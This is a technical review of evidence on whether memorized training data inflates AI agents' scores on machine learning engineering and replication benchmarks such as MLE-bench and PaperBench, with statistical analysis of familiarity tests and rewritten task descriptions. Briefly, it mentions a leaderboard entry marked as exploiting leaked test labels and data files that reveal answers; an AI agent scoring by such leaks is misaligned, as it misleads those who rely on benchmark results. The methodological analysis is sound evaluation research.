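# Evidence on score inflation from memorization in machine learning engineering and replication benchmarks

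## ML engineering and replication benchmarks, and how memory could raise a score

Machine learning engineering benchmarks test whether an AI agent can build a machine learning model, which involves reading a problem, preparing the data, writing and running training code, and improving on the first result. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that lets it run code, keep notes and try again. Replication benchmarks test whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's code, results or findings. AI developers use both kinds of benchmark to gauge how far AI could take over AI research.

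Most of these benchmarks reuse public material, either papers or past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Language models are trained on text from the public web, so a model's training data may include the task, forum threads about it and the winning code. Some of the model's score may then come from memorizing this material.

### What the agent gets and what it hands in

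Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench*, an offline test, from 75 past Kaggle competitions. They began with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped the community-run ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. As a precaution against memorization, one of their criteria was that the dataset should not be heavily used outside Kaggle. They rated 22 of the 75 competitions as low in complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time. They rated another 38 as medium and 15 as high, which means more than ten hours.

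For each competition the agent receives the description from the Kaggle page, the dataset and some general instructions. It then has up to 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. What it must leave behind is a CSV file with a prediction for every test item. A checking tool tells the agent whether the file has a valid format, as often as the agent asks, but never gives a score. Afterwards a script grades the file with the competition's own metric and compares the result with a snapshot of the final human leaderboard. The submission earns a medal if it would have earned one from Kaggle, and the cut-offs depend on how many teams took part:

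| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |

The main score is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview running in the AIDE scaffold, scored 16.9%; GPT-4o in the same scaffold scored 8.7%. By February 2026 the top entry in the project's public repository, *mle bench*, had scored 77.8%. That entry is marked as exploiting leaked test labels, and the best entries without the mark scored 61.3%.

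A submission earns a medal by passing a cut-off score, so the effect of memory on the medal rate would depend on how spread out the human scores are. The repository lists three competitions in which the top and median scores hardly differ. In those, a small remembered trick could lift an ordinary submission to a medal. Where the human scores are spread out, a model could gain a good deal from memory and still miss bronze, which would leave the medal rate unchanged.

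*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a replication benchmark that gives an agent one of 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference, along with clarifications from the paper's authors. The agent must write a code repository with a script, reproduce.sh, that regenerates the paper's results. The graders run the script on a fresh machine, and a language model marks the outcome against a rubric the agent never sees. Each rubric is a tree whose smallest items are marked pass or fail (8,316 of them across the 20 papers), and weighted averages combine these marks into a single replication score. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21.0%. Agents may browse the web but may not open the authors' own code or other replications, and the team gave 10 of its 646 runs a score of zero for breaking this rule. The rule doesn't stop a model from recalling code from its training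 data, and Starace and colleagues warn that this data may include the published code. They thought this unlikely for the models of early 2025 because the papers were so new, but the code had been public for longer when later models were trained.

### Labels, code and strategy

The simplest way a model could raise its score from memory is by recalling the test labels, the correct answers for the items it has to predict. Models do sometimes memorize raw data. Chan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's base model could continue the data file of Kaggle's Titanic competition, which is not among MLE-bench's 75 competitions, after seeing its first few rows. MLE-bench's main defence is a rule that a separate trained model must produce the predictions, so the agent may not fill in answers from its own knowledge. A language model checks the logs for violations. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning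 submissions as written directly by the agent, but human reviewers judged all of these flags to be false alarms.

The benchmark's test labels have all been public, even where the test sets were rebuilt. Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a contest ends, so for most competitions Chan and colleagues cut a new test set out of the public training data, usually a tenth of it. This makes any memory of the old test set useless, but every item in the new one comes from a training file that participants could download with the labels included. In four competitions (one on insults, two on toxic comments, one on tagging sounds), the benchmark keeps the original test set and grades against labels that have since become public. The remaining barriers to scoring from memory are the rule and the difficulty of recalling thousands of separate labels.

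An agent can get an undeserved score without memorization if the files it receives leak the answers. According to the repository, the files provided to agents in four of the competitions reveal the test labels or come close to it, and in one of these a single data field is enough for perfect predictions. The maintainers have postponed fixes until a second version. A test for memorization should not count leaks that an agent finds on its own, but memory can still play a part, because a model may have been trained on a forum thread about a leak.

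A model could also reproduce solution code from its training data. The rules forbid agents to look at other people's solutions, and a plagiarism detector compares each submission with the 50 top public notebooks for that competition. Similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and a human review. The detector should catch a near-copy, but it would probably miss a solution that the model partly remembers and rewrites, or one that resembles a notebook outside the 50.

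The rules don't stop a model from reusing a winner's strategy. Kaggle winners often post an account of the type of model they used, the features they derived, how they checked their results, and which quirk of the data they exploited. A model that has learned the contents of such a post can start from the winners' final approach and still write entirely original code. Chan and colleagues concede that reuse at this level is hard to detect. *AgentGA* (2026), a paper on a different agent and a different set of Kaggle tasks, lists much the same things a model might remember, from feature recipes to full solutions. It adds that two agents built on the same model may draw on its memory to different degrees, which complicates comparisons between them, and nobody has measured the difference.

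A replication benchmark gives the agent the paper, so remembering the paper's strategy adds little. It would be more useful to remember the authors' code and the details that the paper leaves out.

### Contamination, memorization and score inflation

Researchers use "contamination" in at least two senses, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition. Traditionally, a model is contaminated if its training data included the test items. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) proposed defining contamination by its effect instead, as artificially inflated performance that does not generalize. They argue that web-scale training data contains samples of almost any task, so under the traditional definition nearly every model is contaminated to some extent and readers learn little about the score from the label.

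Their formal version needs a reference benchmark similar to the original one and a group of reference models. Let *S*(*M*) be model *M*'s score on the original benchmark and *R*(*M*) its score on the reference benchmark. A function *H* corrects for any difference in difficulty: it finds where *R*(*M*) ranks among the reference models, then reads off the score that holds the same rank on the original. Model *M* is contaminated by more than *δ* if

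*S*(*M*) − *H*(*R*(*M*)) > *δ*.

In an illustrative example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the harder original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so its score is inflated by 35 points. Without adjusting for the difference in difficulty, the inflation would appear to be 12 points.

Chan and colleagues adopted this definition for MLE-bench but did not build the matched set of new competitions that the formula requires. Because contamination in one sense often occurs without the other, separate names are clearer. *Contamination* is the presence of tasks, solutions or test data in training. *Memorization* is the ability to reproduce or use specific material from training, from exact rows to a winning strategy. *Score inflation*, which ConStat is meant to measure, is the part of the score that comes from having seen the tasks or their solutions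 and would disappear on new tasks of equal difficulty.

Contamination does not always lead to memorization, because models forget. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions 12 times into the training data of a small model. When the model trained on about 40 tokens (words or word pieces) per parameter, it scored 18 percentage points higher on the inserted questions than on others. At about 300 tokens per parameter, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Many recent models train on at least that much text relative to their size, but the experiments that trained models from scratch only went up to 1.6 billion parameters.

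Memorization does not necessarily raise a score. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, mixed labelled test items into the pretraining text of BERT, an early language model. They then measured how much better BERT did on those items than on unseen ones, both at recalling the label and at the actual task. In one setting, the gap was 15% for recall and under 1% for the task. When the items appeared 200 times in a smaller body of text, the gaps were 60% and almost 40%.

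*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested data closer to Kaggle's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce random rows of several famous datasets, including Titanic. Small changes to the numbers and other reformatting lowered the models' accuracy on memorized datasets by an average of 6 points, but did not affect it on new ones. Memorization had therefore inflated the scores, but in this experiment the language model itself guessed each label, which MLE-bench forbids. An agent that has to train a separate model can't use its memory so directly.

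The most recent evidence shows that models differ widely in how much they recite. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, recited 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval together with their reference solutions, none of which were in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%. Counting every recited item as wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points and DeepSeek's by 1.5. This overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, drops from 100 to 3.7, which is hard to believe as a measure of its coding ability. The adjustment therefore gives an upper limit on how much the recited items raised the scores, but it doesn't cover items that the model saw and did not recite.

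Isolating the effect of exposure requires controlling it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new multiple-choice coding tasks whose right answer depended on a private fact that no model could work out. Singh then trained two versions of the same model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a chance level of 25%, so the model still got most answers wrong after seeing each fact 64 times. These figures depend on Singh's training settings and cannot be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, but they show that even heavy exposure can have a modest effect.

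Memory of one competition is hard to separate from ordinary skill, since human competitors also learn from old write-ups. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items with the same content as test questions but different wording. When such items were as common as they naturally are in training data, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on a set of reasoning puzzles rose by 10 to 11 points, and it also rose on puzzles with no equivalent in the training data. In the team's wider experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though some of those benchmarks were poor matches.

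Something similar could happen with Kaggle. A model that has read thousands of write-ups may have become good at Kaggle competitions in general. The part of its score that comes from this general skill would carry over to new competitions, so it is not score inflation, even if it overstates how the model would do on messier work elsewhere. Any points it gains from knowing the one odd feature that decided a particular contest in 2019 are inflation. Much of what a model knows falls between the two, and I doubt any test could sort it cleanly.

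### Standard errors, confounders and null results

A medal rate is an estimate because an agent's results vary from run to run. The *standard error* measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the average over endless runs. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. GPT-4o's medal rate of 8.7% has a standard error of 0.5 points over 36 runs, which gives an interval of 7.7% to 9.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 7.6% has a standard error of 1.8 points over only three runs, which gives an interval of about 4% to 11%, so these results don't show which model is better.

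These errors cover random variation between runs on a fixed set of competitions. A different sample of 75 competitions would give a different medal rate, which at 8.7% adds a standard error of up to √(0.087 × 0.913 / 75), or about 3.3 percentage points. This extra uncertainty largely cancels when an agent attempts the same 75 competitions under two conditions, but remains in full when two different groups of competitions are compared. More runs per competition don't reduce it, because repeated runs on one task are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for evaluations, cites work in which standard errors that account for this dependence were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

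A *confounder* is a third factor that is related to both exposure and score and distorts the comparison between them. Difficulty is an obvious example, because if the most discussed competitions are also the easiest, a model will do better on familiar competitions without remembering anything. Confounders can also hide inflation. A popular competition leaves more text on the web for a model to learn from, but it also has more teams, so bronze requires a finish in the top 10% instead of the top 40%. If that makes the medal harder to win, it could offset a real benefit from memory.

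Finding no evidence of an effect does not show that the effect is small. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide written for biologists, points out that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but not for it. MLE-bench's hardware experiment is an example. GPT-4o had a medal rate of 8.7% with a GPU and 9.1% without one, with standard errors of 0.5 and 1.0. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 1.0²), about 1.1 points, so the 95% interval for the effect of removing the GPU runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.6. The experiment found no effect, but its results are also compatible with the agent losing a fifth of its medals. The true interval is probably wider, since the result without a GPU rests on three runs.

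Showing that an effect is small requires deciding beforehand what size would matter, then checking that the whole interval stays below it. Here the interval stays below a limit of 3 points but not a limit of 1 point.

The MLE-bench paper by Chan and colleagues concludes that "contamination effects are minimal", based on a comparison of familiarity with performance and on rewritten task descriptions. In slides for a 2025 conference, they wrote that they had not been able to show any effects of contamination, but that it was "still a worry". A non-significant result is enough to support the statement in the slides, but calling the effects minimal requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out meaningful inflation.

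## Correlating a model's familiarity with a competition with its score

Besides rewriting the task descriptions, Chan and colleagues tested for score inflation by measuring how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition and checking whether it scored higher on the familiar ones. They wanted to detect memorized winning strategies, which a plagiarism detector misses. If GPT-4o remembers these strategies better for some competitions than for others, and remembering them helps, its scores should rise with familiarity.

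### How the measure works

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Earlier research had suggested that models assign higher probabilities to the tokens of documents from their training data. Chan and colleagues therefore defined familiarity with a document as the mean probability the model gives to each token, given all the tokens before it. For a document with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₜ, where *t* is its length,

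*F* = (1/*t*) × [*p*(*w*₁) + *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)].

For each competition, MLE-bench took the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically winners' accounts of their approach. It ran these texts through GPT-4o's base model, the version before any training to follow instructions, and averaged the results into one number per competition.

According to *Familiarity experiment*, the guide that accompanies the code, the calculation samples up to 1,000 tokens by default instead of using them all. This adds little noise. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error is at most 0.5/√1000, or 0.016, for one document and under 0.007 for the average of six.

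A more serious problem is what the average responds to, as an invented example shows:

| Text | Probability of each token | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks to the organizers", absent from the training data | 0.05, 0.70, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.45 |
| "Drop rows with frozen sensors", absent from the training data | 0.01, 0.30, 0.25, 0.02, 0.07 | 0.13 |
| "Drop rows with frozen sensors", present in the training data | 0.05, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.26 |

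Exposure doubles the familiarity score of the winning trick, but a polite phrase that the model never saw still scores much higher. The best sign of memorization in the example is the word "frozen", whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20. This raises the average by 0.036, barely more than the 0.030 from the routine word "rows", which rises from 0.30 to 0.45. On a logarithmic scale, which most tests of this type use, the change in "frozen" would count almost six times as much as the change in "rows".

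### The score on the other axis

Chan and colleagues did not plot familiarity against the medal rate. They used a score normalized between two fixed points in each competition, the score of Kaggle's sample submission (a file that shows entrants the required format) and the score needed for gold:

normalized score = (agent − sample) / (gold − sample).

An agent that does no better than the sample file gets 0, and one that reaches the gold threshold gets 1. If the sample file scores 0.50, the gold threshold is 0.90, and the agent scores 0.70, the normalized score is 0.5.

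They observed no positive relationship between familiarity and this score, and concluded that familiarity with Kaggle competitions does not systematically inflate GPT-4o's results.

The normalized score contains more information than a medal because it gives credit for partial success. But it can miss the inflation that most affects the benchmark's main score, the medal rate. Suppose a remembered trick lifts the agent's normalized score from 0.96 to 0.99 in five of the 75 competitions, and the bronze threshold lies between those scores in each. The medal rate rises by 6.7 percentage points, equal to most of GPT-4o's actual rate of 8.7%. The average normalized score rises by only 0.002, which is too small for any correlation based on it to detect.

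### What 75 competitions can show

A correlation coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 75 competitions give only a rough estimate of it. The usual way to find a confidence interval is to convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.118 for 75 competitions. If the true correlation were zero, 95% of such experiments would give a coefficient between about −0.23 and 0.23. An observed coefficient of zero is also compatible with any true correlation in that range.

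A true correlation has an 80% chance of producing a significant result if it is 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), which here means *r* = 0.32.

To estimate how much inflation the test could miss, suppose that GPT-4o remembers exactly half of the competitions, that familiarity identifies them perfectly, and that normalized scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap between the two groups' average scores is then 2*r* times the standard deviation, so a correlation of 0.32 means that the remembered competitions score 0.19 higher on average, about a fifth of the way from the sample submission to gold. That would inflate the benchmark's average by almost 0.10, and the test would miss it one time in five. It would miss an average inflation of 0.07 about half the time.

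These figures are optimistic because many of GPT-4o's scores are zero. Even with AIDE, its best scaffold, only 54.9% of its attempts produced a valid submission, and the rest count as zero. A remembered strategy can't raise the score of an attempt without a valid submission, and these failures add variation to the scores that is unrelated to memory.

In an extreme case, all the failures would fall in the same 34 competitions. If the agent averages 0.6 in the other 41, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and failure is unrelated to familiarity, a correlation of 0.5 among those 41 would shrink to 0.22 across all 75. The test would fail to detect it about half the time. Real failures are spread over more competitions, so the effect is probably smaller. Medal rates would have had a similar problem, since GPT-4o in AIDE won no medals in 11 of the 19 task categories.

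### How well token probabilities reveal exposure

Research suggests that familiarity is a poor guide to what GPT-4o saw in training, although the calculations so far treat it as a perfect one. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) point out in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that many texts are easy for a model to predict even if it never saw them, which makes the signal from a single text very noisy.

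*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how weak the signal can be. It used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and a known training order. For a snapshot of each model partway through training, it compared texts the model had already processed with texts from later in the same shuffled sequence. Because the order was random, the two groups differed only in whether the model had seen them. Classifiers that read the texts without using the model could not tell the groups apart, which confirmed that the comparison was fair.

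They then tried six published detection methods, including one based on the average log-probability of the tokens. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance level. Across five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUCs ran from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5.

Most of those texts had gone through training only once, and repetition leaves a stronger trace. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) continued training a small Pythia model on four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension questions. They measured how predictable these questions became relative to similar held-out questions, then subtracted the same difference in a model without the added questions. Exact copies shifted the average by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases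 by 0.70 and copies with shuffled word order by 0.44. Training only on the answers made the questions and answers together no more predictable than in the comparison model.

The weaker results matter for Kaggle because a model can learn a winning strategy without training on the winner's post. Its training data may include a notebook that uses the same trick, or a blog article that describes it in other words. The tokens of the original post might then be hardly more familiar to the model, even though it has learned the strategy.

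We can use these shifts to estimate which effects the MLE-bench plot could detect. If a measure separates equal-sized seen and unseen groups by *d* standard deviations, its correlation with exposure is *d*/√(*d*² + 4). If exposure is the only link between familiarity and score, the correlation in the plot equals this number times the correlation between exposure and score. The table gives the exposure–score correlation needed for the plot to have an 80% chance of showing an effect. The last column assumes that the model saw all six documents and that their quirks are independent, in which case averaging across the documents multiplies *d* by √6.

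| How the model met the text | *d* | Correlation needed, one document | Correlation needed, six documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exact copies (Shihab and colleagues) | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Four paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Four copies with shuffled words | 0.44 | impossible | 0.67 |
| Answers only | about 0 | impossible | impossible |
| About once in pretraining (best AUC from Wang and colleagues) | 0.05 | impossible | impossible |

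"Impossible" means that the required correlation would exceed 1, so the plot would probably not show the effect of exposure even if exposure completely determined the score. In the most favourable case, the required correlation is 0.41. If half the competitions were remembered and scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the remembered competitions would have to score about 0.25 higher than the others to produce that correlation.

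GPT-4o may well do better than these rows suggest, because it is presumably far larger than the Pythia models and text about popular competitions may occur many times in its training data. Wang and colleagues also note that pretraining exposure can be detected by methods that train many reference models for comparison, which takes much more compute. However, Kaggle pages on whales, brain scans and essay marking differ from one another far more than questions from a single benchmark do, which adds noise to the familiarity measure.

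### Other links between familiarity and score

Familiarity could also correlate with the score for reasons other than memory, such as the model's own ability. A winning post might recommend a well-known image model, standard image augmentations, and averaging over several runs. A model that understands image classification would find this easy to predict without having read it, and would also do well in the competition. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) raises this problem for tests that read a model's internal activations. If the measured text includes the answer, the test may detect the model's competence instead of its exposure. The same objection applies to token probabilities on a winner's write-up, where competence would produce a positive correlation without any memory involved.

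A competition's age could also produce a correlation between familiarity and score, even if memorization doesn't raise scores. People have had longer to copy and discuss an old competition online, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that old competitions may be easier for an agent with today's tools. Difficulty makes a large difference to GPT-4o, which won medals in 19.0% of its attempts at low-complexity competitions but only 3.2% at medium-complexity ones.

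Since the plot has no upward slope, the more worrying confounders are those that push the correlation down. For instance, popular competitions may attract stronger entrants, who raise the gold threshold. If an agent scores 0.80 in a competition where the sample submission scores 0.50 and the gold threshold is 0.90, its normalized score is 0.75. If a stronger field raises the threshold to 0.95, the same submission gets 0.67. Large competitions also have stricter medal rules, which raise the threshold further. With 2,000 teams, only the top 14, or 0.7%, earn gold.

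A simple model shows how a real benefit from memory could disappear. Let all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, let *β* be the effect of familiarity on the score, *γ* the effect of a stronger field, and *ρ* the correlation between familiarity and the strength of the field. The correlation in the plot is then

*r* = *β* + *γρ*.

If *β* = 0.3, *γ* = −0.5 and *ρ* = 0.6, the two parts cancel and *r* = 0. These numbers are invented, and the upward effects of age and ability could just as well outweigh the downward one, in which case the null result would be better evidence against inflation than it appears. Chan and colleagues correlated the two quantities without adjusting for the number of teams, the date or the difficulty, so we can't tell from their result which effects are larger. Most of the data for such an adjustment is public. With 75 competitions the adjustment would be crude,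 but it could show whether the null result depends on leaving these factors out.

### No unseen competitions to compare with

A more basic problem is that the plot may not include any competitions GPT-4o hadn't seen, which even a perfect measure of familiarity and a much larger benchmark would not fix. Chan and colleagues accept that models may have trained on all public Kaggle material. If GPT-4o saw all 75 competitions, the plot can only compare those it saw more of with those it saw less of.

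Inflation that is the same for every competition would not show up in the correlation. If memory adds 0.10 to every normalized score, each point in the plot moves up by 0.10 and the correlation doesn't change. The correlation could also miss inflation if the benefit of familiarity levels off. A model might learn the winning trick from the first few copies of a post, while further copies only make the wording more predictable. Familiarity would then keep varying among competitions whose scores had already gained all they could.

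A proper test needs texts that the model has certainly not seen and that otherwise resemble the seen ones. Zarzecki and colleagues ran three methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a dataset. Across 25 models, the methods were right in only 201 of 335 checks. One method compares the suspect texts with unseen ones. It was right in 28 of 32 checks when the researchers supplied unseen texts from the same source, but it gave false alarms when the two sets differed in content or style.

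Adding recent competitions to the familiarity plot would have the same problem. Their write-ups mention newer software and models, so their tokens would be less predictable for reasons unrelated to exposure. As a warning, Wang and colleagues cite a test set of Wikipedia articles in which the seen articles were written before 2017 and the unseen ones after the start of 2023. A classifier that used only word counts, without any language model, identified 94.7% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones.

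Braun lists three ways to get a suitable comparison group: withhold a random half of the items before training, commission new items that closely match the old ones, or use a held-out part of the same collection of text. Only the random split makes the groups comparable by design, and only a model's developer can carry it out. The developer could remove everything its filters can find about a random half of the competitions from the training data, then compare the agent's scores on the two halves. This would measure inflation directly, without token probabilities.

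One such comparison would still be imprecise, because at a medal rate of 8.7%, the difference between groups of 37 and 38 competitions has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points. Training a second version of the model on the opposite half, as Singh did with coding tasks, would remove much of that error, because each competition could then be compared across a model that trained on it and one that did not.

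## Rewriting task descriptions so that the competition is hard to recognize

Chan and colleagues also tested for inflation by rewriting the task descriptions so that the competitions were hard to recognize. If an agent wins medals by recognizing a competition and recalling how people solved it, it should win fewer with the rewritten descriptions. Differences between competitions in age, difficulty and number of teams could distort the familiarity correlation, but they can't distort this test, because the agent attempts the same competitions under both descriptions. The test can also detect inflation that is equal across all competitions, which a correlation would miss.

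### The experiment and its margin of error

Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle, and any text that was not strictly required. They also gave the AIDE scaffold a setting that hides its own references to Kaggle. GPT-4o then attempted the full set of rewritten tasks in AIDE 10 times, once per seed.

Its medal rate was 8.5% on the original descriptions and 8.4% on the rewritten ones, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points. The standard error of the difference is

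√(0.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.17 points,

so the 95% interval for the drop caused by rewriting is 0.1 ± 2.3, or from −2.2 to 2.4 points. A drop of 2.4 points would be 28% of the original score. GPT-4o wins about 6.4 medals per run, and the experiment can't exclude that 1.8 of them depended on recognizing the competition.

This experiment can reliably detect only fairly large inflation. A true drop of 3.3 points, almost two fifths of the score, has an 80% chance of producing a significant result, and a true drop of 2 points has about a 40% chance. GPT-4o's medal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take around 70 runs per condition. At 1,800 GPU hours per run, the two conditions would take about 250,000 GPU hours in total.

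These standard errors cover only repeated runs on the same 75 competitions, and the effect of the disguise may vary from one competition to another. Suppose that in two of the 75, the agent always wins a medal with the original description and never with the disguised one, and that the disguise changes nothing in the rest. The true drop is then 2.7 percentage points, but another 75 competitions from the same pool could easily include none like these two, or four. The interval therefore applies to MLE-bench's own tasks, and an interval for Kaggle competitions as a whole would have to be wider.

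The result also depends mostly on the easier competitions. About two thirds of GPT-4o's medals come from the 22 low-complexity tasks, where a standard approach may be enough to win one. The model wins so few medals in the other 53 that rewriting the descriptions could hardly reduce the number, even if it remembers the winning solution but can't get it to work.

### What the rewritten descriptions still give away

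Chan and colleagues print both the original and rewritten descriptions of one competition, champs-scalar-coupling. Entrants in this 2019 competition predicted the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule.

| Element | Original description | Rewritten description |
|---|---|---|
| Host | CHAMPS, a research group spanning four British universities | Removed |
| Title, deadlines and prizes | "Predicting Molecular Properties", August 2019, $30,000 in total | Removed |
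| Scientific background | Several paragraphs on nuclear magnetic resonance | Removed |
| Metric | Formula, explanation and best possible score | One sentence |
| Target column | scalar_coupling_constant | Unchanged |
| Data files | mulliken_charges.csv, magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv and others | Unchanged |
| Codes for types of coupling | For example, 2JHC | Unchanged |
| Row numbers in the sample submission | Starting at 2324604 | Unchanged |

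A language model might still recognize the competition from the new version, even though a person skimming it would not, because the target column's name still contains two of the three words in "champs-scalar-coupling". The file and column names may be better cues than the title, because any public notebook for the competition has to load those files and refer to those columns. A model trained on such notebooks would have seen the names next to the solution code.

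The data can also reveal the source. *CoRTeC* (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the header and the first few characters of the Adult dataset, a well-known table of census records, and the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 word for word. Adult is an extreme case, since its opening rows appear in many tutorials, and MLE-bench avoids datasets that are widely used outside Kaggle. But AIDE shows the model a preview of the data, so rewriting only the description leaves these cues in place.

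Chan and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o could still name the competitions, though they could have checked by asking it. Disguises often fail such checks. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of real changes at organizations, disguised 38 candidate cases, but only 10 passed the first recognition screen, and the rest needed heavier disguises. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), a study of life science benchmarks, replaced gene names with either descriptions of the genes' functions or meaningless codes. A model instructed to identify the genes recovered the exact name from 114 of 120 descriptions, but from only 2 of 72 prompts with codes. The rewritten champs task is closer to the descriptions, because it omits the competition's name but explains exactly what the data contains.

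If the disguise fails for some competitions, the upper limit on inflation rises. Let *m* be the number of points that memory adds to the medal rate, and let *h* be the share of those points that the disguise removes. The expected drop is *h* × *m*, so an upper limit of 2.4 points on the drop means that

*m* ≤ 2.4 / *h*.

If the disguise is perfect, *h* is 1 and the limit is 2.4 points. If it removes half of the benefit, *h* is 0.5 and the limit is 4.8 points, more than half of GPT-4o's 8.5% score. If *h* is below about 0.28, the limit exceeds the whole score and the experiment rules out nothing. Nobody has measured *h* for these descriptions.

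Even a description that nobody could trace to its source might not bring *h* to 1, because a model can use what it has learned without recognizing the competition. If it has read that a certain network design wins at predicting atomic interactions, it may try that design on any table of atoms. The models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on reworded test items scored higher on the original items, so this type of learning can still help when the wording changes. Chan and colleagues' experiment is better suited to detecting the cruder behaviour they describe as "naively regurgitating solutions to familiar problems".

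### How rewriting changes the task

Rewriting can also affect scores for reasons unrelated to memory. In the champs example, the original description includes a warning that several extra files, such as the one on electric charges, cover only the training molecules. The rewritten version lists the same files without the warning. An agent could build a model around those charges and then find that they are missing for the molecules it has to predict. Leaving out the warning makes the task slightly harder, so even an agent with no memory of the competition could lose points.

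Shorter instructions may also make a task easier, which could hide a real drop in scores from disguising the competition. With the original descriptions, only about 55% of GPT-4o's attempts produce a valid submission, and about 15% of those earn a medal. If clearer instructions raised the valid share to 65% and the new submissions did equally well, the medal rate would rise by 1.5 points, enough to cancel a 1.5-point drop from lost recognition. The new submissions would probably do worse, since they would come from tasks the agent finds hard, but a fairly small rise in the valid share could still offset a drop of this size. Reporting the valid share for the rewritten tasks would help show whether this happened.

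Some evidence suggests that the format of a task description affects an agent's performance. Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues (2025) compared MLE-bench's obfuscated descriptions with the structured ones in *ML2B*, their benchmark of Kaggle tasks in 14 languages. The structured descriptions give the objective, the metric and the meaning of each column in separate fields. The researchers ran DeepSeek-Reasoner in AIDE on each of 10 competitions, three times per format, with a three-hour limit. All 30 runs with structured descriptions succeeded, compared with 25 of the 30 with obfuscated descriptions, which had one failure in each of five competitions. The structured format had the better average score in five of the 10 competitions.

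Failed runs alone may explain the better averages. Trofimova and colleagues gave each failure the worst possible score, which was 0 where higher is better and 100 where lower is better. If two runs score 0.90 and the third fails, the average is 0.60. If two runs have an error of 0.5 and the third fails, the average error is almost 34. A single failure would almost guarantee a win for the other format. The structured descriptions won five competitions, and five competitions had a failed run. If these are the same five, the structured descriptions made the agent more reliable but did not lead it to better models.

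Even the difference in reliability is uncertain. If the formats were equally reliable, five failures among 60 runs would all occur in the same format about 5% of the time, and runs on the same competition are not fully independent. It is also unclear which 10 competitions were shared, because only one of the 35 in ML2B's published list, on ventilator pressure, is among MLE-bench's 75.

Trofimova and colleagues conclude that clear descriptions help the model understand a task "without enabling memorization-based shortcuts". Their comparison can't rule out such shortcuts, because it did not include the original Kaggle text, and a structured description could help either by being clearer or by making the competition easier to recognize. The comparison does suggest that an agent may fail more often with MLE-bench's rewritten descriptions than with another wording of similar content. Such failures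 would lower the score on the rewritten tasks, and the gap would look like inflation on the originals.

The same ambiguity affects tests on ordinary questions. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording benchmark questions makes models gain some correct answers and lose others, so a drop after rewording may reflect sensitivity to phrasing instead of contamination. To help separate the two, the agent could also receive a third description that is as short and plain as the disguised one but keeps the competition's name. Any difference in score between the two short versions would then be due to the disguise.

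A rephrasing test in mathematics was about as precise as the MLE-bench experiment. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collected 121 olympiad-level problems whose answer is an object with certain properties, such as a matrix. GPT-4o rephrased the problems, and 12 models were tested on both versions. Most scored about the same on both, but o1-mini scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points lower on the rephrased problems (± two standard errors).

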